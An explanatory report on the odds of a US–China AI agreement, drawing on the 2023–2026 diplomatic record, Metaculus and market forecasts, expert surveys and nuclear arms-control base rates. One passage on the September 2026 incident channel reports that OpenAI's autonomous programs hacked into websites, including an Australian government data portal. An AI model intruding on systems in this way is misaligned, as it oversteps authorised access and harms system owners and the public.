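# How Likely Is an International AI Agreement? Forecasts, Base Rates and Precedents from Arms Control and Climate

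## What counts as an AI agreement, and how far have the United States and China got?

An international AI agreement is an understanding between governments about how they will build, use or oversee artificial intelligence. It can be anything from a page of shared concerns that ministers adopt at a summit to a deal in which two governments cap the computing power their companies may use to train new models and let each other's inspectors into the data centres to check. Governments have adopted several such summit statements since 2023, but the United States and China have never signed anything that limits the AI either country may develop.

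The United States and China matter most because their companies build nearly all of the most capable systems, and a limit that left out either country would leave a leading developer unrestricted. Forecasters mostly give low odds that the two will sign and keep such a limit. But these odds are hard to interpret without knowing what each forecaster counts as an agreement. Two forecasters with the same expectations can give 5% and 60% for "a US–China AI agreement" if the first means a verified treaty and the second means a hotline.

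### From joint statement to verified treaty

Diplomats have six main forms to choose from, here in rough order of strength.

| Kind | What the governments take on | US–China example on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Joint statement | They put their names to shared views and promise no particular act | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 |
| Regular dialogue | Their officials meet on a schedule and exchange views | Dialogue agreed in September 2026 |
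| Incident channel | Each side has a known way to reach the other when something goes wrong | Channel agreed in September 2026 |
| Political commitment | Each promises to do or not do something, with no legal obligation | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons, 2024 |
| Executive agreement | The US president binds the country in international law without a two-thirds vote of the Senate | None |
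| Treaty with verification | States bind themselves after domestic approval, and each has the means to check on the others | None |

The order is only rough, because an agreement's legal force doesn't determine how much it restricts. The 1963 memorandum that set up the Moscow–Washington hotline was legally binding, but it only obliged the two governments to keep a line open. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was only a political commitment in American law, yet Iran accepted intrusive inspections under it. A forecaster therefore needs to know both whether an agreement is binding and whether it limits anything. A *treaty-level agreement* here means a binding agreement between states that limits or monitors AI development. An executive agreement can meet that definition. A hotline agreement can't, even if it is binding, because it doesn't limit or monitor AI development. Hotlines and dialogues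 are *confidence-building measures*, modest steps that lower the risk of misunderstanding.

Executive agreements are the most likely way to bypass the Senate. They are as binding as treaties under international law and differ only domestically. The United States and China already have one on science and technology, dating from 1979. They renewed it in December 2024 after narrowing it to basic research.

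A binding treaty on AI exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The United States signed on the first day, but China is not a signatory. Even if China joined, the convention would constrain the two countries' rivalry very little, because national defence falls outside its scope and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

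### The record from 2023 to 2026

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, adopted the Bletchley Declaration. They acknowledged that the most capable models could do serious, even catastrophic, harm, and resolved to work together on understanding the risks. The declaration does not oblige any government to act. At the follow-up summit in Paris in February 2025, China signed the closing statement but the United States refused.

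The two governments also held bilateral talks. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for a first dialogue on AI, which did not become a regular series. In November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They signed no joint document, but both governments included the point in their written summaries of the meeting. This is a political commitment with no verification, and a later president could drop it without notice. But it is more specific than anything in the Bletchley text, because both sides say they will not hand a particular decision, the launch of nuclear weapons, to a machine.

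Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025 changed the terms of negotiation. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in South Korea that autumn, Xi promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation that could set governance rules, while the United States rejected efforts to regulate AI in international bodies, as Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reported. That left bilateral talks, conducted through meetings between the two presidents.

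Trump went to Beijing in May 2026, the first visit by a US president since 2017. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of May 17, the presidents agreed that their countries should build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". They also set up two bilateral boards, on trade and on investment. The visit produced little on AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* attributes an agreement to improve communication on AI-related risks to the May and September meetings combined, but the named arrangements date from September, so the May meeting looks like preparation.

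Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026 produced the most substantial written result so far. The White House published its account in a second *Fact Sheet* (2026) on September 25, Washington time. Its wording on AI, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), describes a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, also reported the dialogue and the channel, with the next round of dialogue in November.

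That match is good evidence, because each government told its own public, in its own name, that it had agreed to the same two things. The accounts differ on one point. The White House said the two countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred term, but Beijing kept writing "AI". China's foreign ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and neither confirmed nor denied Trump's claim that Xi liked the new name. Parallel statements let each government describe the bargain in its own terms without having to answer for the other's. The new name can also mislead forecasters, because the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is about AI in general. In the specialist literature, superintelligence means a system far more capable than people in nearly every field, and there is a draft agreement to halt its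 development.

The channel is meant to give the United States and China a way to assure each other that an AI incident is not a deliberate attack. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, had acknowledged that its autonomous programs hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that if such programs got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, neither government had a clear way to give the other that assurance. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* relays his argument, along with a doubt from Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder, who asked whether the text defines an incident and who sits at each end of the line.

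Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, found that the fact sheet does not say what would count as an incident, though American negotiators had earlier proposed an alert system for AI incidents that amount to national security threats. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it was also unclear what notifications each side would have to give the other. The governments published a fact sheet and a foreign ministry statement, though Berkowitz calls the result a "pact" and some looser coverage describes a signed pact.

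American officials were also quick to set limits. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. Trump said at the time of the September meeting that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to ChinaTechNews's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

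Expectations for the November 2026 meeting in Shenzhen came mainly from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had led the American side in the September preparations. In a November 10 speech, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the talks would advance the dialogue and that the two sides expected to share methods for testing advanced models. Trump and Xi met for about an hour on November 19, on the sidelines of the APEC summit.

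Accounts of what they agreed on AI differ, and they are not equally solid. The Chinese account is in writing. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, in which Xi says the two countries "should" strengthen communication and coordination against safety risks and ensure that AI stays under human control. It presents this as Xi's view rather than a joint decision. It does report a joint decision to draw up an "action plan" for the relationship as a whole, but *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry gave no details or timeline for the plan.

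The American account comes from spoken remarks. Trump told reporters that he and Xi agreed it was good to have guardrails for AI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day Bessent went further on CNBC, saying the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not authorise major operations alone. The White House had still not released a summary of the meeting when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* confirmed that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement Bessent described.

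Bessent's report is plausible, since the understanding he describes extends the 2024 commitment from nuclear weapons to military operations generally and fits with what Xi said about human control. But the Chinese text does not mention military systems. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report that compares the understanding with the 2024 commitment, raises the practical question of whether a commander could approve an operation as a whole or a human would have to confirm every strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. On present evidence, the Shenzhen understanding is broader than the 2024 commitment but weaker, because both governments put the earlier one in writing.

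On the same trip, Trump, Xi and Russia's Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration on peace that covered nuclear risk, United Nations reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of officials in international courts, but not AI. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with it. Trump told the APEC summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. A new American rule further restricting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect on the day Trump met Xi.

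**December 2026.** When The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) appeared on December 3, Trump and Xi had yet to hold their fourth meeting of the year, due at the Group of 20 summit in Miami. The article suggests that even modest measures move slowly. The two militaries were still trying to finish a memorandum on preventing accidents, which Beijing had revealed after the September visit. They had not finished it, even though the subject was an old one for them and their working groups had met twice in November, partly because officials within the US administration disagreed.

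Nothing in this record is close to a treaty. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told reporters before Shenzhen that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The facts so far fit both a sceptical and a more hopeful reading. A sceptic could say that little has changed, because the two governments had a dialogue in 2024, let it lapse, and agreed in 2026 to set one up again, with the incident channel as the only new mechanism. A more hopeful reader could reply that an American president who is openly hostile to regulating AI agreed to the 2026 arrangements, which suggests that some interest in avoiding accidents survives changes of government.

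### Signature, ratification, entry into force and compliance

Suppose the two countries did negotiate a treaty. "Will there be a treaty?" would still be four questions.

*Signature* is when representatives put their names to the final text. For most treaties, this does not yet bind the state to the terms, though the state is supposed to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. Many executive agreements need no ratification and take effect on signature. *Ratification* is the domestic approval that makes a signed treaty binding. In the United States, it needs the consent of two thirds of the senators voting, and the Senate's record is itself a reason for caution. *Entry into force* is the date from which the treaty binds its parties. A treaty between two countries usually takes effect once both have ratified it. A treaty among many countries sets a threshold. The Council of Europe's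 convention requires five ratifications, at least three of them by Council member states.

*Compliance* means that the parties do what they promised. It does not happen on a particular date, and outsiders may be unable to see it. Judging it depends on *verification*, the means by which each party checks that the others are keeping the agreement. Nobody could establish a breach of the Shenzhen understanding on military AI, because nobody has said which operations count as major or how much human involvement is enough.

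Forecasting platforms deal with such ambiguity through *resolution criteria*, the written rules that decide whether a question ends as yes or no. Small changes in these rules can reverse the answer. The answer to "Will the United States sign a binding international treaty on AI?" has been yes since September 2024, when it signed the Council of Europe's treaty. The answer to "Will the United States and China announce a bilateral arrangement on AI in 2026?" became yes in September 2026, but that month's announcement would not count if the question specified a "binding" arrangement or "limits on development".

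A treaty can enter into force only if the parties first sign and then ratify it. The probability of entry into force is therefore the probability of signature, times the probability of ratification given signature, times the probability that any remaining conditions are then met. Because each factor is at most one, a treaty is never more likely to enter into force than to be signed, and it is usually a good deal less likely.

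### What the numbers mean

A *probability* here is a degree of belief. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance to a treaty by 2030 thinks it unlikely but plausible. A single outcome cannot show that the forecaster was wrong, because events with a 10% probability do sometimes happen.

A long run of forecasts can be checked for *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. If someone is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance will happen. Calibration is necessary, but it is fairly easy to achieve. If one proposed treaty in ten succeeds, a person who answers "10%" every time will be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing the treaties likely to succeed from the rest.

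The *Brier score* penalises that kind of evasion as well as error. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over all the questions, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 10% scores 0.01 if the event does not happen and 0.81 if it does, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

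Forecasters commonly get a figure such as the 10% from a *base rate*, which is how often that kind of event has happened in comparable past cases. Those cases are the *reference class*, and most of the argument is about which ones to include. For example, the United States and China shared a statement, dialogue or channel on AI in at least three of the four years from 2023 to 2026, so a forecaster who counts any of these would expect more soon. Counting only treaty-level agreements on AI between the two gives none. Four years without one are too few to estimate the rate of a rare event, so forecasters turn to older treaties on other subjects.

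The last concept is the *annual rate*, the chance that the event happens in any one year, given that it has not happened yet. It lets us compare forecasts with different deadlines. If the annual rate stays at 4%, the chance of getting through one year without an agreement is 96%, and the chance of getting through five is 0.96⁵, or about 82%. That leaves about an 18% chance of an agreement within five years, so a forecaster who says 4% for the coming year may agree with one who says 18% for the coming five. In general, if the annual rate *r* is constant, the probability of an agreement within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

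## What odds have forecasters given?

In June 2026, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 9% chance that the United States and China would agree to limit advanced AI development before 2029. Metaculus is a website where volunteers post probabilities and build up a scored track record. This forecast comes from 144 people, while the other forecasts of a US–China treaty come from 26 people or fewer.

Some published odds are far higher, up to 71%. But the high figures come from questions with distant deadlines, looser wording or very few forecasters, so the range is weaker evidence of disagreement than it seems.

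### The Metaculus questions

Metaculus combines individual forecasts into one community figure, roughly a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. The question that stood at 9% reads "US and China reach an agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029?", where *frontier* means the most capable models of the day. The wording does not specify a legal form, so an executive agreement could count, and perhaps a political commitment too. The dialogue and incident channel of September 2026 do not count because neither limits what anyone may develop.

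A month later, forecasters gave a much higher figure on a Metaculus question with the same deadline, *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety*, which stood at 35% from 86 forecasters. It resolves yes only if the new body has at least three members of the Group of Seven (G7), a group of large, rich democracies. Britain, Japan and Canada could set one up without the United States or China, and it wouldn't have to restrict anything. The difference between 35% and 9% gives a rough idea of how much the odds drop when the United States and China have to agree with each other and accept a limit.

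Two older Metaculus questions are about treaties. In *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), forecasters estimate the chance that both countries will be parties to a treaty that "controls or monitors AI development". *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* covers the same kind of treaty but requires only that both countries sign it. The most recent forecasts, from October 2025, are in Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, a page that collects related questions.

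| Event | Date of reading | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are party to a treaty | October 2024 | – | 20% | 30% | 37% |
| Both are party to a treaty | July 2025 | – | 19% | 30% | 40% |
| Both are party to a treaty | October 2025 | 22 | 16% | 25% | – |
| Both have signed a treaty | January 2025 | 19 | 35% | 59% | 71% |
| Both have signed a treaty | October 2025 | 26 | 26% | 40% | 50% |

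The deadlines fall on January 1, so "by 2030" means before 2030 begins. Metaculus, for example, settled the "party to" question for 2025 as a no on January 1, 2025.

Because of the word "monitors", both treaty questions could resolve as yes if the two governments signed a treaty to tell each other about their largest training runs but capped none of them. The question about limiting frontier AI would still resolve as no.

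### Why "signed" and "party to" give such different odds

In October 2025, forecasters gave a 26% chance that a treaty would be signed by 2030 and a 16% chance that both countries would be party to one by then. Some gap makes sense, because a signed treaty still has to be ratified, and ratification can fail. The forecasts imply about a 62% chance (16/26) that a treaty signed by 2030 also binds both countries by then. For 2035, the implied chance is about 63% (25/40).

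Those two ratios should be further apart. A treaty signed in 2028 or 2029 could easily miss a 2030 deadline while the Senate was still debating it. By 2035, a smaller share of signed treaties should be awaiting ratification, so the ratio should be higher. The similarity suggests that the forecasters did not work through signature and ratification as separate steps, or that different people answered the two questions.

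The older readings suggest that the crowd explains much of the gap between the two forecasts. In January 2025, the "signed" figure for 2035 was 59%, while Metaculus had shown 30% for "party to" three months earlier, a gap of 29 points. By October 2025 the gap had roughly halved to 15 points, although the wording had not changed.

A change in who was forecasting, or in how carefully they forecast, fits the pattern better than the news does. The American refusal to sign the Paris summit statement in February 2025 should have lowered both sets of odds, but the "party to" figure for 2035 was 30% in both October 2024 and July 2025, and only later fell to 25%.

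A median of 19 answers is easy to move. The median is the tenth-lowest answer, but if seven new forecasters all give low answers, it can drop to between the sixth and seventh lowest of the original answers without any of the original forecasters changing their mind. The extra weight given to recent forecasts can make the shift larger.

The treaty also does not have to be bilateral. The United States had already signed the Council of Europe's convention when the January 2025 forecasters gave their 35%, so some of them may have thought the question would resolve yes if China signed it too. Whether that convention "controls or monitors AI development" is debatable. A forecaster who thought it did would reasonably give higher odds than one who pictured the two presidents signing a new arms control treaty.

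The January 2025 figures therefore deserve little weight, including the 71%, which is the highest number in circulation. For signature by 2030, a range of 16% to 26% is more defensible. The bottom of the range follows from the "party to" forecast, since signature can hardly be less likely than membership. (States can sometimes join an existing treaty without having signed it, but the two countries that negotiated an AI treaty would almost certainly sign it.)

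### The 2023 workshop

The oldest of these forecasts comes from a two-day workshop that Metaculus ran in the spring of 2023 with the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind that year's open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced AI. About 20 people took part, some of them specialists in AI or AI policy and the rest Pro Forecasters, whom Metaculus engages for their track records. Wehsener, Walker and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, put these forecasters in the top 2% on the platform.

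The organisers began with four sketches of the world in 2030, which varied in how fast AI advanced, how many developers stayed at the frontier, and how far companies and countries cooperated. The specialists listed and ranked developments that would make each outcome more likely. For the top twenty or so, the group identified policies the US government might adopt and steps the leading companies might take together, and turned these into forecasting questions. Mixed teams, each with at least one Pro Forecaster, then gave probabilities. Many questions were conditional. For example, teams estimated the chance of a policy if an accident happened first and the chance if it did not.

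The median forecast for a US–China treaty requiring "mutual transparency over large training runs" by 2030 was 16%. Such a treaty would allow monitoring of training runs but would not limit their size. Participants gave an 8.5% chance that the US president would publicly take a stance against AI racing by 2025, and a 5% chance that China's president would.

On average, only five or six people answered each question, so one or two different answers could have changed 16% to 10% or 25%. Metaculus described the forecasts as having "low to moderate resilience", meaning that further information or discussion could easily shift them.

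In the workshop's best-known forecast, participants gave a 10% chance that by 2025 the United States would restrict the computing power allowed in training runs, rising to 30% if a "moderate AI catastrophe" happened first. They reasoned that such a warning could make people consider proposals that had been politically unthinkable.

A disaster counted as a *moderate catastrophe* if one senior official (such as a cabinet member or foreign minister) from any of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council publicly expressed concern about it. The definition set no minimum number of deaths, so an event could qualify without the mass casualties the term suggests. Participants thought such an event 80% likely by 2030.

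That 80% limits how much a warning shot could have raised the chance of a treaty in these forecasts. Let *p* be the chance of the transparency treaty if a moderate catastrophe happens by 2030, and *q* the chance if it does not. Then 0.8*p* + 0.2*q* = 0.16. Even if *q* is zero, *p* is only 0.16/0.8, or 20%. The participants can't have believed that a moderate catastrophe would make a treaty likely, because they already expected the catastrophe and still said 16%. The two medians came from small and possibly different groups, though, so they need not fit together exactly. The workshop's definition also covered much worse disasters, which could still have a much larger effect than a moderate one.

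One of the four sketches did include a treaty. In that scenario, terrorists use an AI model to find and fabricate blackmail material on politicians in several countries, including the United States and China. Public outrage builds support for a pause, and the United States proposes a treaty banning training runs above about 10²⁸ operations. China resists, then complies because access to AI chips depends on taking part.

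In that story, China is at least five years behind, but in June 2026, 49 Metaculus forecasters expected the American lead at the start of 2027 to be about two months on each of three measures. The United States still has some control over chip supplies, but it would be asking a near-equal to stop rather than a country years from the threshold.

### Prediction markets

A *prediction market* is an exchange where people trade contracts on an event. If a contract pays $1 when the event happens and sells for 8 cents, the price can be read as a probability of roughly 8%. That reading is reliable only if enough traders have enough at stake to correct a bad price, and markets on AI agreements have mostly lacked such traders.

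The clearest real-money example comes from Polymarket, a large prediction market. On May 11, 2026, shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing, Polymarket opened contracts in its *Trump-Xi Summit* market on what Trump might announce by May 22. One would pay out if the administration announced a US–China "AI safety channel", a very weak form of agreement. The rules counted any formal dialogue or communication mechanism on AI safety, risk or governance, provided the announcement was definitive.

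Two days after the market opened, seven people had traded a total of $72, according to Struct, a site that tracks these trades. The price of a yes had ranged from 38 to 65 cents. One trade of 20 contracts, with about $20 at stake between buyer and seller, went through at 38 cents, down from 62 cents two hours earlier. A 38% forecast quoted from that market would have reflected a single trade between two people.

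By May 18, after the summit had ended with little on AI, trading had reached $11,807 and the price had fallen to 8%. This market was more serious, but still small. All the summit contracts together had drawn $177,206, and a separate Polymarket contract on a US–China tariff agreement drew $173,000 from 681 traders, according to Struct.

Orrery's *Trump-Xi Summit*, another market tracker, then showed the AI channel contract at 100 cents on May 24, up almost 94 cents in a day. That price normally means traders regard a contract as settled in favour of yes, although Orrery tells users to check the official resolution before treating a move as news. If the contract did pay out, it did so on something vaguer than the dialogue and channel that the two governments named in September. Either way, the 8% was a forecast for the next four days, not an estimate of whether the two countries would set up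 a channel that year.

Manifold, a site where people bet play money on user-written questions, has several longer-term markets. They cover much stronger agreements and have even fewer traders.

- Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* stood at 23% in March 2026. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. A yes requires a formal halt by the end of 2033 on training or deploying systems above some threshold, with serious enforcement. Nine people had traded about 3,300 units of play money.
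- Manifold's *Which AI Hardware Governance Scenarios Will Come True?* stood at 34% in May 2026 for a US–China AI treaty, possibly non-binding, that uses hardware-enabled mechanisms by 2030. These are features built into chips that help outsiders check or restrict how someone uses them. Three people had traded 40 units across all the scenarios on the page.
- Manifold's *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark* showed 25% in May 2026 for a joint commitment by the end of 2027. Nobody had traded at all.

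The 34% is barely a forecast. Two other scenarios on the same page stood at exactly 50%, the usual starting probability for a new answer on Manifold, so one or two small bets probably moved this one to 34%.

The 25% is only the market's opening price, not a forecast. The automated system that wrote the question estimated 7%. Its rationale was that vague language on AI safety is considerably more likely, but a yes requires a specific shared set of tests or evaluation standards in an official document with senior endorsement. Neither sharing test methods, as Bessent expects the two countries to do, nor formally recognising each other's tests would be enough. Both countries would have to adopt identical tests.

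### Expert surveys

Surveys of specialists avoid the problem of relying on only three forecasters, but the largest ones have mostly asked about related questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a standing panel of 339 experts, known as LEAP, who give monthly forecasts about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, compares their answers with those of the general public and of superforecasters, people selected for their unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. Topics have ranged from robotics to security and geopolitics.

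The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports results from the panel's ninth round, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Experts gave 25% for 2028 and 75% for 2034. The experts' forecasts imply a chance of more than 10% a year, however one reads the deadlines.

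Two days after the round closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models from the American company Anthropic. The suspension did not count, because the question was about initial release and the models were already out, but it looks like the kind of event the experts had in mind.

Forecasts of purely American measures are a useful comparison because such measures don't need China's consent. In May 2026, Polymarket put the chance of a federal AI safety law by the end of the year at 30%, with $98,190 traded. The contract covered a broad range of laws, including limits on releasing, training or using certain systems. Limits on computing power looked much less likely, since Metaculus put the chance of US restrictions on computing capacity at 39.9% even with a deadline of 2050. A US–China cap on training would almost certainly need such a restriction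 on the American side, so doubts about domestic politics, and not just rivalry with China, account for some of the low odds on an agreement.

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed a different group of people, who know diplomacy better than AI. It collected 362 responses between April 30 and June 16, 2026, mostly from its own members and from institutes in its international network. In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal report that 73% of respondents rated themselves as familiar or deeply familiar with international relations, against 39% for technical developments in AI. The sample was also narrow, since 84% lived in North America and 41% of those who gave their age were 65 or older.

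Respondents used a slider to rate how coherent they expected AI governance to be in 2035, from every major country running its own competing system to all of them following common rules with enforcement. On a scale where 100 is fully coherent, the mean was 32 and the median 29. More than 80% of respondents chose a score below 50.

A score of 32 does not mean a 32% chance of a treaty, because CFR did not ask for that probability. Someone certain that governance will be a patchwork with a few common standards could answer 32, and so could someone who sees a one-in-three chance of a comprehensive treaty and a two-in-three chance of nothing. The probability of a treaty therefore cannot be calculated from the scores.

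More survey respondents named a US–China agreement than any other option as the most likely catalyst for a binding multilateral deal. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal call that "a dim prospect", but this is their own comment on relations between the two countries, and the respondents gave no odds on it. They also write that more than 70% of respondents thought a serious accident was the most likely trigger for change. The full results support a weaker claim, that more than 70% thought an accident, or a binding treaty, would make governance more coherent if it happened.

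### The same odds as annual rates

A 9% chance before 2029 and a 16% chance before 2030 are hard to compare directly, because forecasters gave them at different times and they cover periods of different lengths. Converting each to a constant annual rate makes them comparable. If the probability of an agreement within *n* years is *P*, the annual rate is *r* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*).

The question with the 9% forecast had about 2.6 years left in June 2026. The chance of no agreement was 0.91, and 0.91^(1/2.6) is about 0.964, so the annual rate is roughly 3.6%. The same calculation gives the following annual rates for the other forecasts.

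| Forecast | Date of reading | Years left | Probability | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement to limit frontier AI before 2029 | June 2026 | 2.6 | 9% | 3.6% |
| Party to a treaty by 2030 | October 2025 | 4.2 | 16% | 4.1% |
| Party to a treaty by 2035 | October 2025 | 9.2 | 25% | 3.1% |
| Treaty signed by 2030 | October 2025 | 4.2 | 26% | 6.9% |
| Treaty signed by 2035 | October 2025 | 9.2 | 40% | 5.4% |
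| Treaty signed by 2030 | January 2025 | 5.0 | 35% | 8.3% |
| Workshop: transparency treaty by 2030 | Spring 2023 | 6.7 | 16% | 2.6% |
| Manifold: moratorium by the end of 2033 | March 2026 | 7.8 | 23% | 3.3% |

Five of the eight rates lie between 2.6% and 4.1%, and the three "signed" forecasts are higher. The 9% and 16% forecasts both work out to about one chance in 25 each year.

The similarity between these rates is partly luck. An agreement to limit AI is harder to get than a treaty that only monitors it, but easier to complete than a treaty that both countries must ratify. These differences push the odds in opposite directions and may roughly cancel out. The Manifold moratorium is harder to reconcile with the other forecasts, because a worldwide halt with serious enforcement is a far more demanding event, yet its rate is about the same. The nine people betting on it are using play money,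 and the question doesn't close for almost eight years, so they have little reason to push the price down to a realistic level.

The conversion also assumes a constant rate, which the Metaculus forecasters evidently didn't expect. If a 4.1% annual rate continued after 2030, the chance of both countries being party to a treaty by 2035 would be about 32%, but the crowd put it at 25%. Together, the crowd's 2030 and 2035 forecasts imply that if there is no treaty by 2030, the annual rate over the next five years will be only about 2.2%.

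This could be a considered view. If an agreement is either coming fairly soon or not coming at all, each year without one is evidence that none is coming. A forecaster might also expect that a limit will stop being worth negotiating as AI advances. But people who estimate probabilities for several deadlines at once also tend to add too little for the later ones, and with 22 forecasters it is hard to tell these explanations apart.

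Annual rates also help update old forecasts. The 9% forecast dates from before the September 2026 visit and the Shenzhen meeting. By early December, about 2.1 years remained until the deadline, so the same 3.6% annual rate would give about 7%. A forecaster who still says 9% in December therefore thinks a limit is somewhat more likely per year than it looked in June.

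## How often, and how quickly, do rival states sign arms control agreements?

The Metaculus forecasts for a US–China limit on AI, or a treaty binding both countries, imply a probability of about 4% a year. The closest precedent is nuclear arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) signed limits on their nuclear forces in seven of the 80 years from 1946 to 2025, or about 9% of years. The United States and China have signed no such limits since they opened diplomatic relations in 1979. A standard rule for estimating the probability of events that have never happened gives about 2% a year for the US–China case. A forecaster who starts from the US–Soviet record therefore gets an annual probability more than four times as high as one who starts from the US–China record.

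### Seven signing years out of eighty

These are the agreements in which Washington and Moscow accepted limits on their nuclear forces, with one early failure at the top.

| Agreement | What it limited | Talks began | Signed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | All atomic weapons | June 1946 | Never | – |
| SALT I and the ABM Treaty | Long-range missile launchers; missile defences | November 1969 | May 1972 | 2.5 years |
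| SALT II | Long-range missile launchers and bombers | November 1972 | June 1979 | 6.6 years |
| INF Treaty | Ground-launched missiles of intermediate range (a ban) | November 1981 | December 1987 | 6.0 years |
| START I | Long-range warheads, missiles and bombers | June 1982 | July 1991 | 9.1 years |
| START II | Long-range warheads, with a ban on land-based missiles carrying several | January 1992 | January 1993 | 0.9 years |
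| SORT | Deployed long-range warheads | November 2001 | May 2002 | 0.5 years |
| New START | Deployed long-range warheads, missiles and bombers | May 2009 | April 2010 | 0.9 years |

SALT stands for Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, ABM for Anti-Ballistic Missile, INF for Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces, START for Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty and SORT for Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty.

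The two governments signed SALT I and the ABM Treaty on the same day, so they count as one signing year. Seven signing years in 80 is a rate of 8.75% a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one signature in three years is 1 − 0.9125³, or 24%.

The starting year makes little difference. Counting from 1950, because the Soviet Union had no bomb until 1949, gives 9.2%. The assumption of a constant rate is harder to defend. The two countries signed no limits in the first 26 years, five between 1972 and 1993, and two in the next 32 years, so the 24% is an average over very different periods. The Congressional Research Service's catalogue *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* describes progress from the early 1970s as often slow and dependent on the wider relationship between the two countries, and says the pace picked up as the Cold War ended. Edelman (2021), in *Arms Control*, writes that many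 arms controllers look back on 1988 to 1998 as the "golden era".

### How long the talks took

The seven agreements took an average of 3.8 years from the first formal talks to signature, with a median of 2.5 years. The four that the United States signed with the Soviet Union averaged six years, and the three it signed with Russia averaged about nine months.

After 1991, Washington and Moscow were on better terms, and they also had START I to build on. Its negotiators had spent nine years on questions such as how to count warheads inside missiles and who could inspect what, and their successors reused many of the answers. SORT was short and had no verification rules of its own. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds a similar pattern across nuclear arms control, where each of the strongest verification systems followed a weaker one. For example,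 the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range missiles, where the stakes were higher.

Seven cases are too few to show how much of the speed came from better relations and how much from the inherited text. A first US–China limit on AI would have neither advantage, so the six-year Soviet average is probably a better guide than 3.8 years.

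The start dates also involve some judgement. SALT I took more than five years if measured from early 1967, when President Lyndon Johnson proposed talks on strategic arms. The INF figure includes over a year without talks, after the Soviet delegation walked out in November 1983.

A negotiation can also finish abruptly. Vaynman writes in *Enemies in Agreement* that the INF talks were stalled when President Ronald Reagan met his advisers on September 10, 1987. The level of verification was still the main open question, and the officials disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty three months later. A forecast based on the state of the talks that September could easily have been too pessimistic.

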